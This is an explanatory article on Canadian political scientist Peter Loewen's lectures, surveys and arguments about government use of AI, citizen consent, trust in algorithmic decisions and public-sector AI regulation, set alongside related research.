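# Peter Loewen on AI, democratic government and regulation

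## Who Peter Loewen is and where he speaks about AI

Peter John Loewen is a Canadian political scientist who studies how citizens and politicians make decisions. He joined the University of Toronto in 2010 and has been dean of the College of Arts and Sciences at Cornell University, in New York State, since August 2024. He also talks to civil servants, journalists and general audiences about artificial intelligence (AI) in government. He argues that governments should use more AI, that they need citizens' consent to do so, and that fear of automation can become a political force.

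### His posts

Loewen earned his first degree at Mount Allison University in 2002 and his doctorate at the Université de Montréal in 2008, according to the Munk School's staff profile, *Peter Loewen*. At the University of Toronto he rose from assistant to full professor in eight years. From 2016 he directed the university's School of Public Policy and Governance, which in 2018 merged into what is now the Munk School of Global Affairs & Public Policy. In September 2021 the Munk School (2021) announced him as its next director, for a term from 1 November 2021 to the end of June 2026.

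He left about two years early. A committee of Cornell's trustees approved his five-year appointment as dean from 1 August 2024, which local radio station WHCU reported in *Cornell appoints new dean to College of Arts and Sciences*. He was still dean in early 2026, when he was teaching an undergraduate course on disagreement, the subject of The Cornell Daily Sun's *Disagreements Are ‘At The Heart of a Healthy University’* (2026).

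Loewen is a scholar of elections who came to lecture on machine learning through two further posts at Toronto. He directed the Policy, Elections and Representation Lab (PEARL), a Munk School group that works mainly with surveys, experiments and social media data. He was also an associate director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, where computer scientists work with lawyers, philosophers and social scientists. His own research focuses on how people think and behave. For example, he has run bargaining games with sitting legislators and tested how voters' views of automation shift when they learn about trade-offs. So he speaks with more authority on how citizens react to a machine's decision than on what the machine can do.

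### The public record

Loewen's interventions on AI begin in 2019 and take several forms.

- Policy report, July 2019. With Benjamin Allen Stevens, a research associate at the Munk School, he wrote the Public Policy Forum's *Automation, AI and Anxiety* (2019), on Canadians' fear of losing work to machines. He also presented it at the Forum's conference on the future of work.
- Interviews, 2019. He discussed the same findings on the business channel BNN Bloomberg, which the University of Toronto's *Canadians don't believe AI and automation will affect their jobs* summarised, and gave advice on tax, employment insurance and retraining in the University of Toronto's *How can governments prepare for the future of work?*
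- Lectures to civil servants, 2021 and 2022. The federal government's training body ran eight events on AI with the Schwartz Reisman Institute. Loewen lectured at the first, on 5 November 2021, and the recording came out the following May as the Canada School of Public Service's *Artificial Intelligence Is Here Series* (2022). At a later event the Canada School of Public Service had him speak on citizen consent and the barriers to it, of which he counted four. He returned for the closing session, where the Canada School of Public Service billed him on why democracies stand to gain more from AI than autocracies.
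- Podcasts, up to 2024. On an episode of the University of Toronto's *What Now?* he discussed political campaigns. People dislike finding that they may be talking to a machine, he said, and not knowing whether the campaign itself is behind it makes matters far worse, because unease then turns into a sense that something is corrupt.
- International survey, 2024. He led the study behind the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence (GPO-AI)* (2024), which covers 21 countries.
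- Cornell, since August 2024. The Cornell Chronicle's *Optimism about AI lowest in US, says A&S dean* reported on his opinion research and on his view that fairness is crucial to how the public sees AI in government.

Loewen has written for the *Globe and Mail*, the *Toronto Star*, the *National Post* and others, but no signed newspaper article by him on AI has surfaced. His *Ottawa Citizen* columns in the Munk School's *Loewen* (2014) cover topics including party defections in Alberta and the hockey player Jean Béliveau. Those in the Munk School's *Peter Loewen for Ottawa Citizen* (2016) are about opposition parties and electoral reform.

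His written work on AI is therefore mostly survey research, published in the two reports and some journal articles. His case for algorithms in government is almost entirely spoken and survives in transcripts. This affects how far a given statement can be relied on. In the November 2021 lecture he told civil servants that "emerging research is very clear" that people accept a decision more readily when a human has had some part in it, but he named no study. A lecture to generalists does not need footnotes, but the evidence for the claim has to come from experiments published elsewhere.

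### Algorithmic government, and two kinds of algorithm

The November 2021 event is the best introduction to his vocabulary. Taki Sarantakis, then president of the School, asked him what he meant by "algorithmic government". Loewen said that government sets policy, carries it out and evaluates it, and that an algorithm, meaning any rule for computing a conclusion from data, could replace or support a human decision at each stage. His example was the Canada Emergency Response Benefit, the income support that millions of people applied for during the pandemic. A computer can check an applicant's details against the criteria and declare them eligible without any official seeing the file.

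By this definition, algorithmic government is not very new. Sarantakis joked that Canada had been doing it since 1867, because a bureaucracy applies a body of rules to particular cases. Loewen agreed up to a point. Public services already summarize information, pass two or three options to someone senior and sometimes review the result, so it is easier to see where a machine might fit than in, say, a small business whose owner improvises through the day.

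The broad definition is useful for calming an audience, but it covers both simple eligibility checks and machine learning systems, which raise different problems. Gillian Hadfield, the legal scholar and economist who then directed the Schwartz Reisman Institute, had drawn this distinction earlier in the same session.

In conventional software, people write every rule. Hadfield's example was a public health office that wants to reach the unvaccinated. A programmer writes a rule that puts any resident missing from the vaccination records on the priority list. If the list turns out to neglect one neighbourhood, somebody can read the code, identify the faulty line and find out who asked for it.

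Machine learning starts from a goal and a stock of past data. The office would supply old records of infections, vaccinations, medical conditions and bus travel, and ask which rule would have kept infections lowest. The program begins with a more or less random guess, measures its error, adjusts the weight it gives each factor and repeats the process, perhaps millions of times. Developers usually fit the model on the largest part of the data, use a second part to check and tune it, and keep a third for a final test on cases not used in either step. The finished model then scores new cases. Its appeal is that it may have picked up a link no official had suspected, such as one between crowded buses and infection. But no person wrote the rule, so nobody can simply look up the reason for it.

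Both speakers had this kind of predictive model in mind. The event took place a year before ChatGPT's release, and their examples are loans, benefits and tax audits, where a system sorts or scores people. They hardly discuss systems that draft text or carry out long tasks on their own.

### What he thinks machines could fix

Loewen's lecture begins with four difficulties that he thinks civil servants in every government face. They have an enormous number of decisions to make. Those decisions should serve the purposes of the policy, and they should be fair in both procedure and result. Governments should also learn from these decisions, but they seldom do. For example, an official who sends a tax return to audit may never hear whether the suspicion was right, and has no time to find out.

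He argued that AI could help with each. A machine works fast and does not tire. It reaches the same decision whenever it is given the same data, whereas a person's judgment can shift with mood, weather or prejudice. It can also compare outcomes across far more past cases than an official could. The best candidates for automation are therefore decisions that come in large numbers and use the same criteria every time. He guessed that nine in ten such decisions are easy.

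Two of these promises, continual learning and consistency, are in tension. Retraining can change the system's decisions, so two identical applicants may get different answers if one applies before an update and the other after it. Loewen did attach a condition ("under certain parameters"), but he did not pursue the point. In a benefits office, someone would have to decide how often the rules may change and whether people refused under the old version can apply again.

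He was more explicit about the risks. If loan officers have marked down applicants from one group for years, a model trained on their decisions will probably learn to do the same, and do it faster. He also discussed the need to explain decisions. Few people care how an air conditioner works, he said, but an entrepreneur refused a government loan wants to know what would have to change next time. Citizens use the reasons for a decision to judge whether to trust the decision-maker in future.

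His last risk concerns consent and procedure, which he illustrated with a parking ticket. A driver contests a $100 fine before a clerk who stares out of the window instead of listening, then cancels it. The driver is pleased about the money but still feels badly treated. If the next driver has the same ticket and the same inattentive clerk but has to pay, even the first driver will be troubled. People care about how officials reach a decision as well as what they decide. Loewen thinks a machine has trouble satisfying them even when its answers are good, because they also want another person to hear them. He therefore recommends keeping a "human in the loop", someone who reviews or takes the decision that the machine has prepared. He conceded that this cannot happen in every case, which is a large concession because he recommends automation chiefly to handle the great volume of cases.

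### Consent, and how to measure it

Citizen consent here means that people accept, on reflection, both what government does and how it decides. The absence of complaint is not enough, because someone may put up with an automated refusal without knowing that a machine was involved, and may object on finding out.

Loewen's field studies such reactions with surveys. An ordinary opinion poll records what people think at one moment, and the 21-country study is largely of this type. Its team questioned more than 1,000 people in each country in October and November 2023, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI*. Results like these show where opinion is more or less favorable, but they cannot show what would change it.

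A survey experiment can, within limits, show whether one detail changes people's judgments. Suppose 2,000 people read about a rejected loan application and rate how fair the decision was. Half of them, picked at random, read that an official made the decision, and the other half read an otherwise identical text in which an algorithm made it. Because people were assigned to the groups by chance alone, a clear gap between the average ratings must come from the one detail that differed. Loewen told the civil servants that the fundamental problem of causal inference is that nobody can observe what would have happened had the decision gone the other way. The experiment gets around this problem by using each group's ratings to estimate how the other group would have rated the version it didn't read, since no one person can read both versions fresh.

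The weakness of this kind of experiment is that respondents have nothing at stake. They spend a minute on an imaginary applicant, with no loan of their own at risk. The experiment measures their first judgment of a procedure described to them. It is harder to find out whether people would still consent after living under that procedure for some years.

### The Canadian setting

Loewen's civil service audience already had rules to follow. Hadfield told them that AI was being developed and deployed in "almost a complete regulatory vacuum", which fairly described private industry in 2021 but not federal departments. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees the administration, had issued a Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. It requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that scores a system's likely effect on people's rights,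 health and economic interests and assigns it one of four levels. A system at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

In the lecture, Loewen sorts decisions first by volume and repetition, while the directive sorts them by their consequences. The two approaches often agree, as with a routine benefit renewal. They conflict over immigration files, one of his own examples of an overwhelming backlog, because the number of files favours automation, but a decision that can change the course of a life is a reason to involve a person.

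Parliament has had less success regulating AI in private companies. The government introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022. The bill's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have placed duties on firms with "high-impact" systems, but it exempted federal institutions, so it would not have governed the uses Loewen talks about. The bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued.

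The next government was more enthusiastic about AI. In May 2025 Prime Minister Mark Carney made Evan Solomon Canada's first minister for artificial intelligence and digital innovation. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Do you trust AI to deliver your EI* linked the appointment to Carney's pledge to balance the operating budget by capping the size of the public service and raising its productivity. In August Solomon announced an agreement with the Canadian AI company Cohere to look for where its tools could improve public services. The Tyee's *Say Hi Tech Bro Carney* (2025) raised concerns about the deal because of Cohere's lobbying and its reported ties to the American company Palantir. Policy Options reported that in October Solomon gave a committee of 28 a month to gather ideas for a new national strategy.

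Loewen told civil servants in 2021 that AI was worth having because it might make public services better, not only cheaper. That argument is harder to make to the people who would have to work with AI when it is tied to a cap on staff.

Critics on both sides have criticised federal policy. In *AI action plan*, a 2025 opinion article, Landry and Conway-Smith called the government's use of AI narrow and overly cautious, limited mostly to summarising reports and drafting memos. By May 2026, civil service training had moved from explaining what AI is to explaining the rules around it. In the Canada School of Public Service's *The Current State of Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), the law professor Abdi Aidid taught public servants about bias, transparency and accountability.

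An objection in Policy Options bears most directly on Loewen's own proposals. People tend to treat a computer's output as authoritative, especially when they are short of time, and officials who rely on such systems may lose the skill to notice mistakes. If so, a human in the loop might assure citizens that a person has heard them, which is what Loewen chiefly wants, but catch few of the machine's errors. Citizens would then be consenting to human review that protects them less than they think.

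## The 2021 lecture on whether citizens will accept government by algorithm

Loewen set out his views on citizen consent most fully at the second event in the same civil service series, a few weeks after the first. The Canada School of Public Service released the recording in May 2022 as *Citizen Consent and the Use of AI in Government*. It consists of a pre-recorded half-hour lecture by Loewen and a live discussion with Wendy Wong, a University of Toronto political scientist who works on human rights and global governance. The lecture draws on surveys that Loewen and three colleagues ran in 18 countries between 2018 and 2020.

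### The case for automation and its limits

Two of his four arguments for automating more decisions came from the first lecture: officials have too many decisions to make them all consistently, and the state rarely learns how they turned out. He added that government grows more complex every year, as each new law or programme adds another layer, and that an organisation in this position should look for ways to simplify. But automation does not simplify the rules themselves, and somebody has to update the software when they change.

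He also argued that a procedure can look fair and still produce worse decisions. American veterans who appeal over their benefits, for example, get a hearing before a human judge, but it lasts about five minutes. This argument is hard to reconcile with his earlier story of the parking ticket, in which the driver resented that nobody listened. If a government replaced the five-minute hearing with a more accurate machine, veterans might get better decisions through a process they liked less.

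He then listed five limits. Officials would struggle to supervise a system that makes many decisions quickly. Delegation always creates a principal-agent problem, in which whoever hands over a task cannot see everything the other party does with it, and a system that keeps learning may make this problem worse. Opaque systems make it hard to give citizens reasons for decisions, as he had said in the first lecture. Large governments are slow to get any new technology into their employees' daily work. Finally, citizens may not consent to government by algorithm.

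### Why consent comes first

Loewen spent the rest of the lecture on consent, which he thought mattered more than the other limits. He argued that democracy works better than other systems because citizens can, over time, rein in a government that goes too far and push one that does too little.

He also had a more tactical reason. Suppose most people do not care whether government uses algorithms, but 10, 15 or 20% care a great deal. That minority may stir up opposition among everyone else. It is also an issue public, a group whose support for the government depends on this one question. Public scrutiny also leaves a department with less attention for its work, which can stop "good programs right in their tracks".

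Loewen's percentages were part of a thought experiment, not a measured threshold. Recent cases suggest that the size of the minority may matter less than what it can prove and whom it can appeal to. Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, a system that scored welfare applications for fraud risk and disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents. Advocacy groups, legal scholars and researchers criticised it until the city suspended it in 2025, according to the Max Planck Institute's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025). In Austria, the data protection authority declared a system for sorting job-seekers illegal in 2020, after finding that it gave lower scores to women and people with disabilities.

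### Eight reasons for using algorithms

The surveys described algorithmic decision-making to respondents and then gave eight reasons why a government might want it. Five concerned efficiency, such as saving time, reducing fraud or employing fewer officials. The other three concerned fairness: decisions would be more consistent, free of officials' biases, and unaffected by an applicant's gender, ethnicity or wealth.

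About 60% of Canadians accepted most of the efficiency reasons and most of the fairness reasons. Roughly 10% accepted most of the efficiency reasons but not most of the fairness reasons, another 10% did the reverse, and 20% did not accept most of either. A quarter accepted all eight reasons and a tenth accepted none. Europeans' answers followed a similar pattern but were less favourable on every item.

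Loewen concluded that support was weak and that there was "no single publicly acceptable justification" for algorithmic government. But a majority of his Canadian respondents accepted every one of the eight reasons. He reasoned that politics consists of giving and accepting reasons, so a policy gains support as people accept more of them. That may be so, but one reason a person finds compelling could count for more than five they merely tolerate. The survey could not measure this because respondents said only whether each reason was acceptable, not how much it mattered to them.

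*Why do citizens support algorithmic government?* (Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues, 2024), which Loewen co-authored, is the more careful published version. It analyses 16,911 people in Canada and 15 European countries, leaving out the United States and Australia. It dates the Canadian survey to 2019, while the lecture gives 2018. In the paper, 55.6% of respondents accepted at least five of the eight reasons, including 19% who accepted all of them, and another 19% accepted none. Reducing fraud was acceptable to 64%, while faster decisions, at 47%, was the only reason that most respondents did not accept.

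They counted "not sure" as a refusal, so some of the 19% who accepted nothing may have had no opinion. They also acknowledged that a single reason might be enough to persuade someone, and suggested further experiments to find out which reasons matter most.

The share of respondents accepting most reasons ranged from 44.3% in France to 67.2% in Italy, but country of residence explained only about 2% of the variation in individual answers. Age mattered more, with the oldest respondent expected to accept about 1.2 more of the eight reasons than the youngest, other things equal. Women and people on low incomes accepted fewer reasons, and educated people accepted more. Right-wing respondents favoured efficiency reasons, while left-wing respondents favoured fairness reasons.

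People may also accept a reason without expecting the government to live up to it. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), based on a 2025 survey in the organisation's mostly wealthy member countries, reported that 43% of people were confident that government AI would bring better-tailored services, but only 35% were confident that it would treat people fairly. It also reported that 35% expected none of the six good outcomes listed. A minister who defends an algorithm as fairer may therefore be giving a reason that most people accept in principle but only a minority believe.

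### The preference for current practice

The next barrier Loewen discussed was status quo bias. His team told Canadians how officials currently decide on immigration, small business loans and tax audits, then presented possible improvements, all of which kept a human involved in the decision. In all three fields, respondents preferred the existing system to every alternative.

Loewen defines status quo bias as preferring an arrangement because it exists, whatever its merits. To detect it, a researcher would have to tell some people that officials make the decisions now and others that an algorithm does, then see whether each group prefers the system it was told is current. In the survey as Loewen described it, officials always decided without the new tool in the current system, so respondents may have liked that system because it was familiar or because they thought it was better.

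It is also unclear how much the result has to do with algorithms. The labels on the immigration slide include "Higher score" and "Lottery", and the bar marked "None" presumably represents the current system. If people also rejected choosing immigrants by lottery, they may dislike change in general or have a separate objection to each proposal.

A later British experiment casts doubt on the claim that people always rate an algorithmic innovation lower. For *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,198 people read short texts about tax administration, welfare and bail decisions. Some texts described how officials do the work today. Others described how AI could do it and the benefits this would bring. Some of the AI texts also included a paragraph on one of three risks: that government would become dependent on AI, that people could not effectively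 challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

Readers of the purely favourable text trusted government half a point more than those who read about officials (3.71 against 3.21). They also felt they had less control over government decisions. When a text mentioned a risk, trust fell below the level for officials and the sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Between 66 and 71% of those who read about a risk wanted government to use less AI.

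Citizens are therefore open to changes in current practice, though their approval is fragile. The experiment is biased against AI in one way, because no version warned readers about the faults of human administration, which can also be opaque and hard to challenge. But it reveals a problem that Loewen's test missed, which is that people can trust a government more for using AI and still feel they have lost some say over it.

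### The surgeon and the algorithm

One experiment in the lecture used a hypothetical case in which a surgeon is treating a patient in critical condition when five more arrive. The surgeon can save the five by leaving the first patient to die, or stay and save only the first. Loewen's team randomly varied whether an administrator or an algorithm made the decision, and whether the decision was to move the surgeon or not. Moving the surgeon is the utilitarian choice because it gives the best overall outcome, while staying reflects the deontological view that some acts are wrong even if they would save more lives.

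Respondents agreed more often with saving the five. They agreed less with either choice when an algorithm made it than when an administrator did. In Canada, the United States and Australia, the choice did not affect whether respondents would trust the same decision-maker in future, but they trusted the algorithm much less than the administrator. In Europe the choice had some effect, but whether an algorithm or an administrator made it mattered more. Even people who approved of the decision trusted an algorithm less. Loewen showed these gaps on graphs but did not say how large they were.

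Loewen drew the broad conclusion that trust "develops independently of algorithmic performance", in the words of *Four barriers to algorithmic government*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's abstract of a seminar talk on the same research. The experiment cannot show this, because it varied a moral choice on which reasonable people disagree, and neither answer was an error. Respondents learned nothing about how often the algorithm was right or whether it did better than the administrator. Acceptance of government AI also depends on the task. People accept it more readily for managing traffic than for medical diagnosis, so a life-and-death dilemma is a poor guide to their views on tax audits.

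The experiment does suggest that people start out with less trust in a machine that makes moral decisions, and later research supports this. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 participants and found that people trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones. Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser's judgment expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a human. People also had less trust in advisers who gave utilitarian advice, whether human or artificial.

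Performance matters a great deal when researchers vary it directly. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked 2,143 people in Britain to choose between pairs of systems for processing visas or parking permits. The researchers randomly varied features such as cost, the right of appeal and accuracy, which ranged from 80 to 99% of decisions correct. Accuracy and cost influenced people's choices more than the amount of human involvement did. A larger human role also did little to make up for a system's other faults. This counts against Loewen's reliance on a human in the loop to win consent. For parking permits that officials could grant at their discretion, respondents preferred to limit the human share of the decision to a quarter.

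Wighton (2026), in *Medical AI*, describes similar evidence from medicine, a 2026 experiment in which 3,000 American adults chose between appointments that involved AI. The AI's performance influenced their trust and choice more than anything else, including whether a clinician was present. The study itself, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, limits this finding to cases where patients have information about performance and notice it. Someone waiting for a benefit decision seldom knows how often the system or the official makes mistakes.

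Performance is not the only thing that affects whether people accept algorithms, though. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute and the Toulouse School of Economics offered more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain a choice between a slower welfare decision by an official and a faster one by AI with a higher risk of wrongful rejection. Many people would accept slightly less accuracy for a faster decision. But many of the British participants said they would still prefer a human caseworker if the AI were just as fast and accurate. People seem to start with a preference for human decisions that good results from AI can weaken but may not remove. This is a more modest claim than Loewen's, and it gives governments a reason to publish their error rates.

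### Fear of job loss

The last barrier is political. In every country Loewen examined, people who worried more about losing jobs to automation were less willing to let government use algorithms. Those who expected automation to increase inequality or limit social mobility were also more opposed. He thought populist politicians might connect these fears to a wider distrust of government.

The pattern is consistent, but it is a correlation. Fear of losing their jobs might turn people against government algorithms, but a general dislike of new technology or a bad experience with officials could also produce both the fear and the opposition. In that case, a retraining scheme that eased people's fears about work would not change their view of an automated benefits office. Researchers could help test this by giving some people information that raises or lowers their fear of job loss, then asking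 everyone about government algorithms.

The evidence that populists oppose government algorithms is weaker still. Earlier in the same lecture, Loewen reported that people with populist views were more likely than others to accept efficiency as a reason for using algorithms. Sidhu and colleagues later found no clear relationship between populism and overall acceptance, although populists were less receptive to reasons based on fairness. These surveys do not show that populist voters already oppose government algorithms, though a politician could still make them a campaign issue.

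### Wong's objections

Wong first pointed out that imperfect people build imperfect algorithms. Like Hadfield at the first event, she distinguished machine learning from conventional software. She said existing rules on transparency and accountability suit conventional software quite well, but people often discover a learning system's mistakes only after it has made them.

Wong's example was Dutch welfare, where errors had penalised thousands or tens of thousands of people before anyone corrected them. She was probably referring to the childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority wrongly accused parents of fraud. The cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. Officials had reviewed the claims a risk-scoring system flagged, so having a human in the loop did not prevent the harm. Wong wanted governments to test any such system against human rights, including equality before the law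 and access to social welfare as well as the more familiar right to privacy.

She also noticed that Loewen's surveys, which found that people distrust algorithms, seem to conflict with research on automation bias, which finds that people defer to them too readily. Wong thought people did not yet know what to make of these machines. The findings may also differ because survey respondents judge a system from outside, while the officials who defer to it have cases to process.

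Wong set a higher standard for consent than Loewen did, saying it should be explicit and informed, unlike the click with which people accept a website's terms. Both were concerned about minorities, but for different reasons. Loewen told officials to take a minority of 10 or 20% seriously because it can obstruct them. Wong worried about the people whom automated decisions are most likely to harm and who may be least able to resist. A government that listened only to effective opponents would overlook them. The Max Planck Institute study supports her concern. It found that welfare claimants were more averse to AI than other people, and that non-claimants overestimated how much claimants would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

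The moderator asked whether widespread algorithmic government was inevitable. Wong said it was a choice, and that government's role should be to help citizens evaluate the technology, not to promote it. Loewen agreed that nothing was inevitable but thought it better to get involved than to stand aside.

### Juries, audits and impact assessments

Loewen accepted that opinion polls were a poor way to obtain consent, despite his professional interest in them. He said people expect different things from different policies. Most drivers tolerate police stopping one speeding car in thousands and imposing a large fine, but they would resent cameras that charged every speeder a small one. Yet nobody thinks it acceptable for most people to cheat on income support as long as a few go to jail. A general poll question about algorithms in government cannot capture these differences.

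His alternative was a standing citizen jury of ordinary people with no stake in the policy. They would learn enough about data and AI to judge particular proposals. A department that wanted to use machine learning in a sensitive way would explain its plan to the jury and ask permission, much as a university researcher applies to a research ethics board. Loewen thought this would be quicker and more flexible than passing a law each time.

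This is his most practical proposal, and it fits his definition of consent as what citizens would accept on reflection, but it has two weaknesses. An ethics board normally requires researchers to obtain the consent of the people they study, whereas Loewen's jury would give permission on other people's behalf. Its members would also have to guess how they would feel in the applicant's position, which is the kind of guess that non-claimants got wrong in the welfare study. Reserving seats for people who depend on the service would help, though those members would not be disinterested. Belgium tried something milder in 2024, when it convened 60 randomly selected citizens to discuss the future of AI in the European Union, according to the OECD. Their report set out views but did not license particular systems.

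A jury can only consider the uses of algorithms it hears about, and Loewen suspected that nobody knew them all. He said some official had surely written a small program to get through applications faster and leave early for the weekend. He therefore wanted regular audits to catalogue what departments were already doing, not to catch rule-breakers.

An audience member asked about the Treasury Board's directive and its impact assessment tool. Loewen called himself a "big fan" but warned that such tools are designed at one moment and need constant revision. They can also give false reassurance. An assessor can compare how a loan system treats men and women because those groups are known in advance. But if the system gives lower scores to people who share a trait nobody has thought to record, the assessor has no groups to compare. Wong added the example of an image classifier that seemed to recognise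 a certain fish but had learned to detect the fingers of the anglers holding it.

Loewen was also asked whether public attitudes would change as AI approached the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves beyond human control. He replied that by then "we're all done for" and turned to a nearer possibility that interested him more. Officials now choose the measures for judging a programme, but a machine might one day pick a hundred measures and combine them in a way that no one could follow. The programme might do well on many of them, and citizens would then have to decide whether to accept a machine's choice of which outcomes to value.

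## The 2022 lecture and 2024 podcast on AI, public service and democracy

Loewen returned to the values behind automated decisions at the eighth and last event of the civil service series. The Canada School of Public Service released a recording of it in September 2022. In a short lecture, he told public servants that machines would take over tasks rather than whole jobs, that human values would matter more as a result, and that democracies would use AI better than autocracies. He was blunter in the live discussion with Gillian Hadfield that followed, especially about privacy and the government's record with technology.

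### Bread on the ground

The argument about values starts from the economic ideas of Avi Goldfarb, a Toronto professor who lectured earlier in the series. Goldfarb treats AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. When something becomes cheaper, whatever people use alongside it becomes more valuable, and people use judgment alongside predictions. A model can estimate which immigrants will do well, which tax return is fraudulent, or whether a short course would get an unemployed person back to work sooner, but it is a poor guide to whether the people affected will think the decision justified. Loewen called the growing importance of such questions the "values premium", and the values he had in mind were trust, transparency and decency.

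Loewen explained decency with an example from *The Decent Society*, by the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit. A truck brings bread to a village during a famine. The crew could hand each villager a loaf, or throw the loaves on the ground and make the villagers scramble for them in the dust. Everyone gets as much to eat either way, but the second way humiliates them. A decent society, on this view, does not humiliate people. Loewen feared that citizens who already face indifference from government would face more of it from "the seeming caprices of an algorithm".

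The example's implications for machines are less clear. The insult comes from the crew, who chose not to hand over the bread. A vending machine would insult nobody, and some claimants might prefer one to an official who looks down on them. Automation humiliates people when its designers make them send the same document four times, or give them a refusal with no reason and nobody to ask. Loewen said the main protectors of these values would be front-line staff and "almost certainly" not the people writing directives. But senior officials decide such things, and front-line staff who cannot change a decision can do no more than treat the claimant politely.

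It is also uncertain who would pay the premium. A department that saves time on files could use that time to listen to applicants, as Hadfield hoped, or it could cut jobs. Even if cheap prediction makes human attention more useful, a finance minister may not fund it.

### Five minutes with a judge

In 2021, Loewen had used American veterans' hearings to argue that a fair procedure can produce poor decisions. This time he added that when researchers measured the veterans' conditions properly, they found no statistical relationship between those conditions and the awards. He said a large share of veterans would still rather have the adjudicator hear them, though the obvious answer would be to use a form, some medical measurements and a computer.

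He had credited the example in 2021 to Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford. Ho's published work supports a weaker claim. Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019) described a Board of Veterans' Appeals where some 90 judges decided about 50,000 cases a year, or two or three per judge every working day, with many legal errors and inconsistent judgments in similar cases. This inconsistency means that two veterans with similar injuries may get different decisions, but it doesn't mean that their injuries make no difference.

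The same research gives reason to doubt that adding a check improves decisions. The Board randomly chose 5% of cases for extra review by a select team of lawyers. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, compared these cases with the rest and found that they fared no better on later appeal. Throughout this period, the Board told Congress that more than 90% of its decisions were accurate.

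As a remedy, Loewen proposed having a machine give the judge the average award for similar cases. The judge would hear the veteran and then go a little above or below that average, for a reason. This keeps the hearing and narrows the gap between lenient and strict judges. But if past awards really have nothing to do with veterans' conditions, a model trained on them will learn nothing useful. Somebody would have to measure the conditions from scratch and decide what each is worth, which is a question of policy. A judge with five minutes may also just accept the machine's number, in which case the hearing would no longer affect the award.

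Software already helps American officials at an earlier stage, when they first rate a claim. A former rater told The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military, that the software was "really hit or miss". A lawyer for veterans said his staff check by hand for evidence it may have missed.

Loewen also imagined a machine that could interview a claimant for 20 or 30 minutes and seem interested in the answers, though he thought convincing machine compassion was "a long, long way away". ChatGPT came out within months. In 2024 Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak reported in *PNAS* that people who had described a difficult situation felt more heard after an AI's reply than after a human's, but felt less heard when the researchers labelled the reply as an AI's. If a government were open about its use of AI, as Loewen wants, its machines would therefore comfort people less.

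### Is the public service ready?

Loewen ended the lecture by claiming that democratic public services are "perhaps more culturally ready" for AI than any other organisation. He had noted in the first lecture that officials routinely pass a few options up to someone senior. He now added that this person has not seen every step but knows the process, and must defend both the decision and how the department reached it. He thought a well-designed AI system with a human in the loop would work in much the same way. He gave the example of a personnel officer choosing whom to train for promotion. Software might find something in an interview transcript that the officer had missed, and the officer would then have to explain what the tool contributed and where their own judgment came in.

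The comparison leaves out that, in a bureaucracy, a minister who doubts a briefing note can ask the analyst why an option disappeared. With a learning system, there may be no one to ask. Hadfield's lecture in the series had distinguished explainable AI from what she calls justifiable AI, a difference that matters for the promotion tool. If the tool marks a candidate down because her answers were short, that may accurately explain her score, but it doesn't justify passing her over.

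Loewen then gave reasons to doubt his own claim. Comparing himself to the gloomy Eeyore, he said there was clearly something wrong with the federal government's ability to buy large technology systems, and that its ageing software would make Canada a "living museum for coding languages". Phoenix, the federal payroll system launched in 2016, had underpaid, overpaid or failed to pay tens of thousands of employees, and he said it was just the beginning. He blamed privacy concerns and institutional conservatism, and wanted bolder experiments with room for failures smaller than Phoenix.

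Caution does not explain Phoenix's failure, though. The Auditor General reported in 2018 that the executives in charge had dropped important functions and cancelled a pilot to save money and time, and had left serious problems out of their briefing to the deputy minister. Loewen compares the chain of recommendations to a good AI system and values it for getting reliable information to a responsible person, which it failed to do in this case.

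He credited the same conservatism with sparing Canada large losses in the pandemic. He said the United States had lost something like $300 billion in income support, and that Canada's Auditor General had so far found no equivalent. In December 2022 the Auditor General reported C$4.6 billion in overpayments to ineligible recipients and at least C$27.4 billion more that the government should investigate. If all of that proved improper, Canada's loss per person would be of the same order as the American loss he cited. The government had paid much of the money based on applicants' own statements, including through the emergency benefit he had used in 2021 to illustrate quick automated eligibility.

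### Trading privacy for public benefit

Loewen said he was no expert on privacy, and he treated it as a question of political leadership. Companies show people every day what they get for their data, such as advertisements they want and a front page that suits them. Governments ask for data without explaining why people should share it, or assume that the public will refuse. He thought leaders should say openly what citizens would give up and gain, and he gave three examples.

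He said the design of COVID Alert, the federal contact-tracing app, was the "most useless possible" and was chosen because it protected privacy best. The app used Bluetooth to swap random codes between nearby phones, and warned users who had been close to someone who later reported a positive test. It did not record names or places, so it could not tell people where they had been exposed or help officials trace other contacts. Canadians downloaded it nearly seven million times, but fewer than 60,000 users had reported a positive test by the time the government retired it in June 2022.

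Besides the privacy-preserving design, other causes were that Alberta and British Columbia never joined and that infected users needed a one-time code from health authorities before the app would warn anyone. England and Wales built an app on the same Apple and Google technology. Chris Wymant, Luca Ferretti and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that it had prevented between 280,000 and 600,000 infections in about three months. An app that kept its users' movements private could evidently be useful if enough people used it and test results reached it quickly.

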